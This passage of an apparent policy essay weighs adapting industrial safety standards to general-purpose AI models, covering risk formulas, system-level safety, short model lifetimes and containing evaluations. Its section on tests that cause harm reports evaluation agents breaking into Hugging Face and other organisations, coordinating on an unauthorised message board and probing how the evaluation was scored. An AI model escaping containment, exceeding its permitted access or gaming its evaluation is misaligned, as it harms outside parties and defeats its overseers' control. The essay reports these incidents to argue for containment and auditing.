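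Drafters of another part, 3-2, tried to derive the levels from a risk score. They rated likelihood from 1 (remote) to 5 (certain) and impact from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), and proposed

target level = (likelihood × impact ÷ 4) − ¼,

rounded down, with a maximum of 4. A likely attack (4) with a major impact (4) gives 3.75, so the target is level 3. Braband objected that the ratings are only ranks. A critical impact is worse than a minor one, but nobody has shown that it is two and a half times as bad, so multiplying the ratings has no clear meaning.

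The formula would be especially unsuitable for catastrophic risks. A critical impact (5) with a remote likelihood (1) gives 1, so the operator would only have to protect the plant against casual or accidental violations. The draft failed its vote and the committee started again. According to ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an industry overview, the version published in 2020 requires a risk assessment but lets the plant's owner choose the method. A planned part on measuring conformance was still unreleased in June 2025.

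A better approach would be to let the possible consequences determine which attacker the safeguards must withstand. *Converging Safety and Security* (2026) describes a draft European standard, prEN 50742, that sets security levels for safety functions by what could happen if someone corrupted them. An AI standard could similarly require any safeguard against pandemic pathogens to withstand a well-funded group, even if nobody knows of such a group.

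Because attackers adapt, a standard cannot promise a fixed rate of misuse. A workable standard is limited to narrower claims, such as "a team with these skills and this budget failed to get past the safeguards in three weeks". Even that claim may not hold for long. A plant can keep most strangers out, but an AI company sells them access, and one person who finds a way around the safeguards can tell everyone else. IEC 62443 requires product suppliers to update their threat models periodically. An AI standard would also need to require a retest soon after a new method of attack became public.

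### The model and the system around it

Capability tiers describe a model, but whether anyone gets hurt also depends on the software, people and procedures around it. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, criticises the International AI Safety Report for concentrating on model outputs. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, he argues that safety is a property of the whole system, whereas reliability can belong to a single component.

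Reliable components aren't enough to make a system safe, and sometimes aren't necessary. In Dobbe's examples, an accurate facial-recognition system can help a malicious user persecute a minority, while wrong aviation weather forecasts seldom lead to accidents because pilots receive updated measurements and train for sudden changes. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also argues that an AI model's safety can't be assessed separately from its surroundings, because a change of context can change the risk.

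Functional safety assessors routinely rate individual components. A controller rated SC 3 (systematic capability 3), for example, keeps that rating only if the buyer follows its safety manual. A general-purpose model could come with a manual stating which filters must stay on, which tools the model may use and when a person must approve its actions. The rating would lapse for a customer who connected the model to anything the manual did not allow.

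Dobbe would probably respond that a controller has a much narrower job. He describes a "curse of flexibility", in which developers keep adding functions to software, since no physical material limits them, until nobody understands what the software should or shouldn't do. He considers generative AI an extreme case. A developer couldn't list every dangerous use in a manual, but it could list the permitted uses and forbid all others, as the manual for ABB's controller does with programming languages. This would make the model less general, and customers might well ignore the restrictions unless the developer could enforce them.

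The manual also offers no protection if the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then run the model without its filters. An auditor would then have to disregard any safeguards that can be removed and assume that the model could be part of any system.

Dobbe's argument limits the scope of an auditable standard but does not rule one out. The standard could cover the model, the safeguards its developer controls and the conditions on its use. It could not certify the products that other companies build, so a hospital or power company would still need its own assessment. Dobbe accepts that product standards can be part of the answer, but thinks they will never be enough because they focus on technical measures.

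### Short lives and little service history

Railway contracts usually require suppliers to support their equipment for more than 25 years, according to Braband. AI developers often replace their best models within months, while the committees responsible for IEC 62443 update it on a five-year cycle. In traditional engineering, the argument that a system is safe can stay largely unchanged until the next redesign or certification, but a developer of general-purpose models may have to revise its argument several times a year.

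Researchers could gather evidence about older AI tools over many years because each tool had a fixed, limited task. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) gives the example of predictive policing. No comparable evidence exists for general-purpose models, so a police force that wants to use one safely has to attempt original research, which few forces can do.

Popular models have short lives, and half a year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence that catastrophes are rare. By the formula for failure-free testing, it supports only the claim, at 95% confidence, that there are at most about six a year. Having millions of users doesn't improve this figure, because the claim concerns catastrophes in the world as a whole. Heavy use is still useful for studying common mistakes, since a model can answer more questions in a week than a specialised tool does in years.

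Smaller incidents are more informative because a developer can count them, such as when a filter misses a dangerous request or an agent exceeds its permissions, and compare the counts with predictions from its tests. Some evidence also remains useful when a new model arrives. If staff have promptly stopped faulty releases for three years, that record helps predict how they will handle the next one, but the old model's score on a biology test is of little use for predicting its successor's abilities.

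Rapid change therefore makes a standard harder to write and more expensive to use, but not unworkable. The drafters would have to specify which evidence a developer can reuse, which changes require new tests and how soon a finding expires. Feakins and colleagues emphasize evidence from the whole life of a system, which helps because a company that collects it continuously doesn't need to start again with every release.

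### Tests that cause harm

A crash test destroys a car without endangering anyone outside the laboratory, but AI evaluations have been less well contained. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 agents, AI systems that can carry out a series of actions by themselves. The agents should have been isolated, but between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

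Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. METR later reported that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers.

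On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that malicious software from one model, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. A month later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

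These incidents create a conflict between accuracy and safety in testing. Precise results require many runs, and eliciting a model's full capabilities requires good tools and fewer safeguards. If each run had a one-in-1,000 chance of reaching an outside system, the chance of it happening at least once in 100 runs would be almost 10%. A developer may also respond to an incident by admitting fewer outside testers, which makes independent checks harder.

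Other industries also run dangerous tests. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test related to its emergency power supply. Engineers usually treat such a test as a hazardous operation with its own limits, monitoring and emergency plan. Those testing a rocket motor can calculate beforehand how far the debris might fly, but how far an AI agent might get depends on its skill, which is what the test is supposed to measure.

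Testers can reduce this difficulty by increasing the danger gradually, starting with a few agents and weak tools and adding more only after reviewing the results. Until they have better evidence, they could contain each model as if it had already reached the next capability tier. The standard could require the same evidence of containment that a safety case for a training run requires, and set a deadline for warning anyone affected.

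The need for containment makes a standard harder to write, because the drafters also have to cover the hazards of the tests they prescribe. The containment clauses would be fairly easy to audit, however. In the Hugging Face case, nine days passed between the start of the attack and OpenAI's finding about its own agents. An auditor could compare that interval with a stated limit without judging how dangerous the model was.

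### Keeping general-purpose models out of safety-critical uses

Some critics would avoid many of these problems by not using general-purpose models where a failure could kill someone. Dobbe considers this the more logical conclusion for many safety-critical settings, where engineers could build simpler models they can analyse. Khlaaf and Myers West insist that models in defence and critical infrastructure must meet the same risk thresholds as other technology. They reject average human performance as a substitute for those thresholds, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. They also reject competition with China as a reason to accept more risk.

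The case for keeping these models out is strong wherever a simpler system does the job. The pressure tank needs a program that opens a valve at 2.6 bar, and a language model would add new ways to fail without benefit. An auditor could also confirm quickly that no such model controls the valve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes a less drastic option, which is to limit the autonomy, generality or intelligence of systems that perform safety-critical functions. The plant's engineers could then use a model to draft maintenance reports without giving it control over the equipment.

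However, this policy would do little about most catastrophic-risk categories. Someone planning a biological attack could use an ordinary chatbot at home, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation. Even if every power station and hospital refused to use general-purpose models, developers would still need rules for testing the models, protecting them from theft and deciding who gets access.

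Supporters of an early standard can point out that other industries also began with imperfect ones. Many engineers once doubted that software belonged in safety systems. The basic terminology of IEC 62443 appeared in 2007, but its current part on risk assessment appeared only in 2020, and several planned parts were still missing in 2025. Meanwhile, organisations had applied the series to buildings, medical devices and transport as well as factories. Dobbe acknowledges that effective safety norms for new technologies have often taken decades to mature. Feakins and colleagues think something like safety integrity levels could help AI developers, despite long-standing reservations about those levels.

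The comparison is less reassuring for the largest harms, because older industries improved their standards partly by learning from accidents. A pandemic is not an acceptable way to learn that a threshold was too high. An imperfect first edition of a standard is much easier to defend if its mistakes are likely to show up in small incidents and if developers must apply the stricter safeguards whenever a test result is unclear.

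People may also trust an early standard too much. Khlaaf warns that using established safety terms without the rigour behind them can give a false sense of safety. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into hard standards, because fixed rules could remove the flexibility that makes safety cases useful. A committee could address both concerns by standardising only the parts that auditors can check consistently and leaving the rest to an argument that others can challenge. Its certificates should avoid the word "safe" and state the model version, the harms assessed, the attacker assumed and the date the finding expires.
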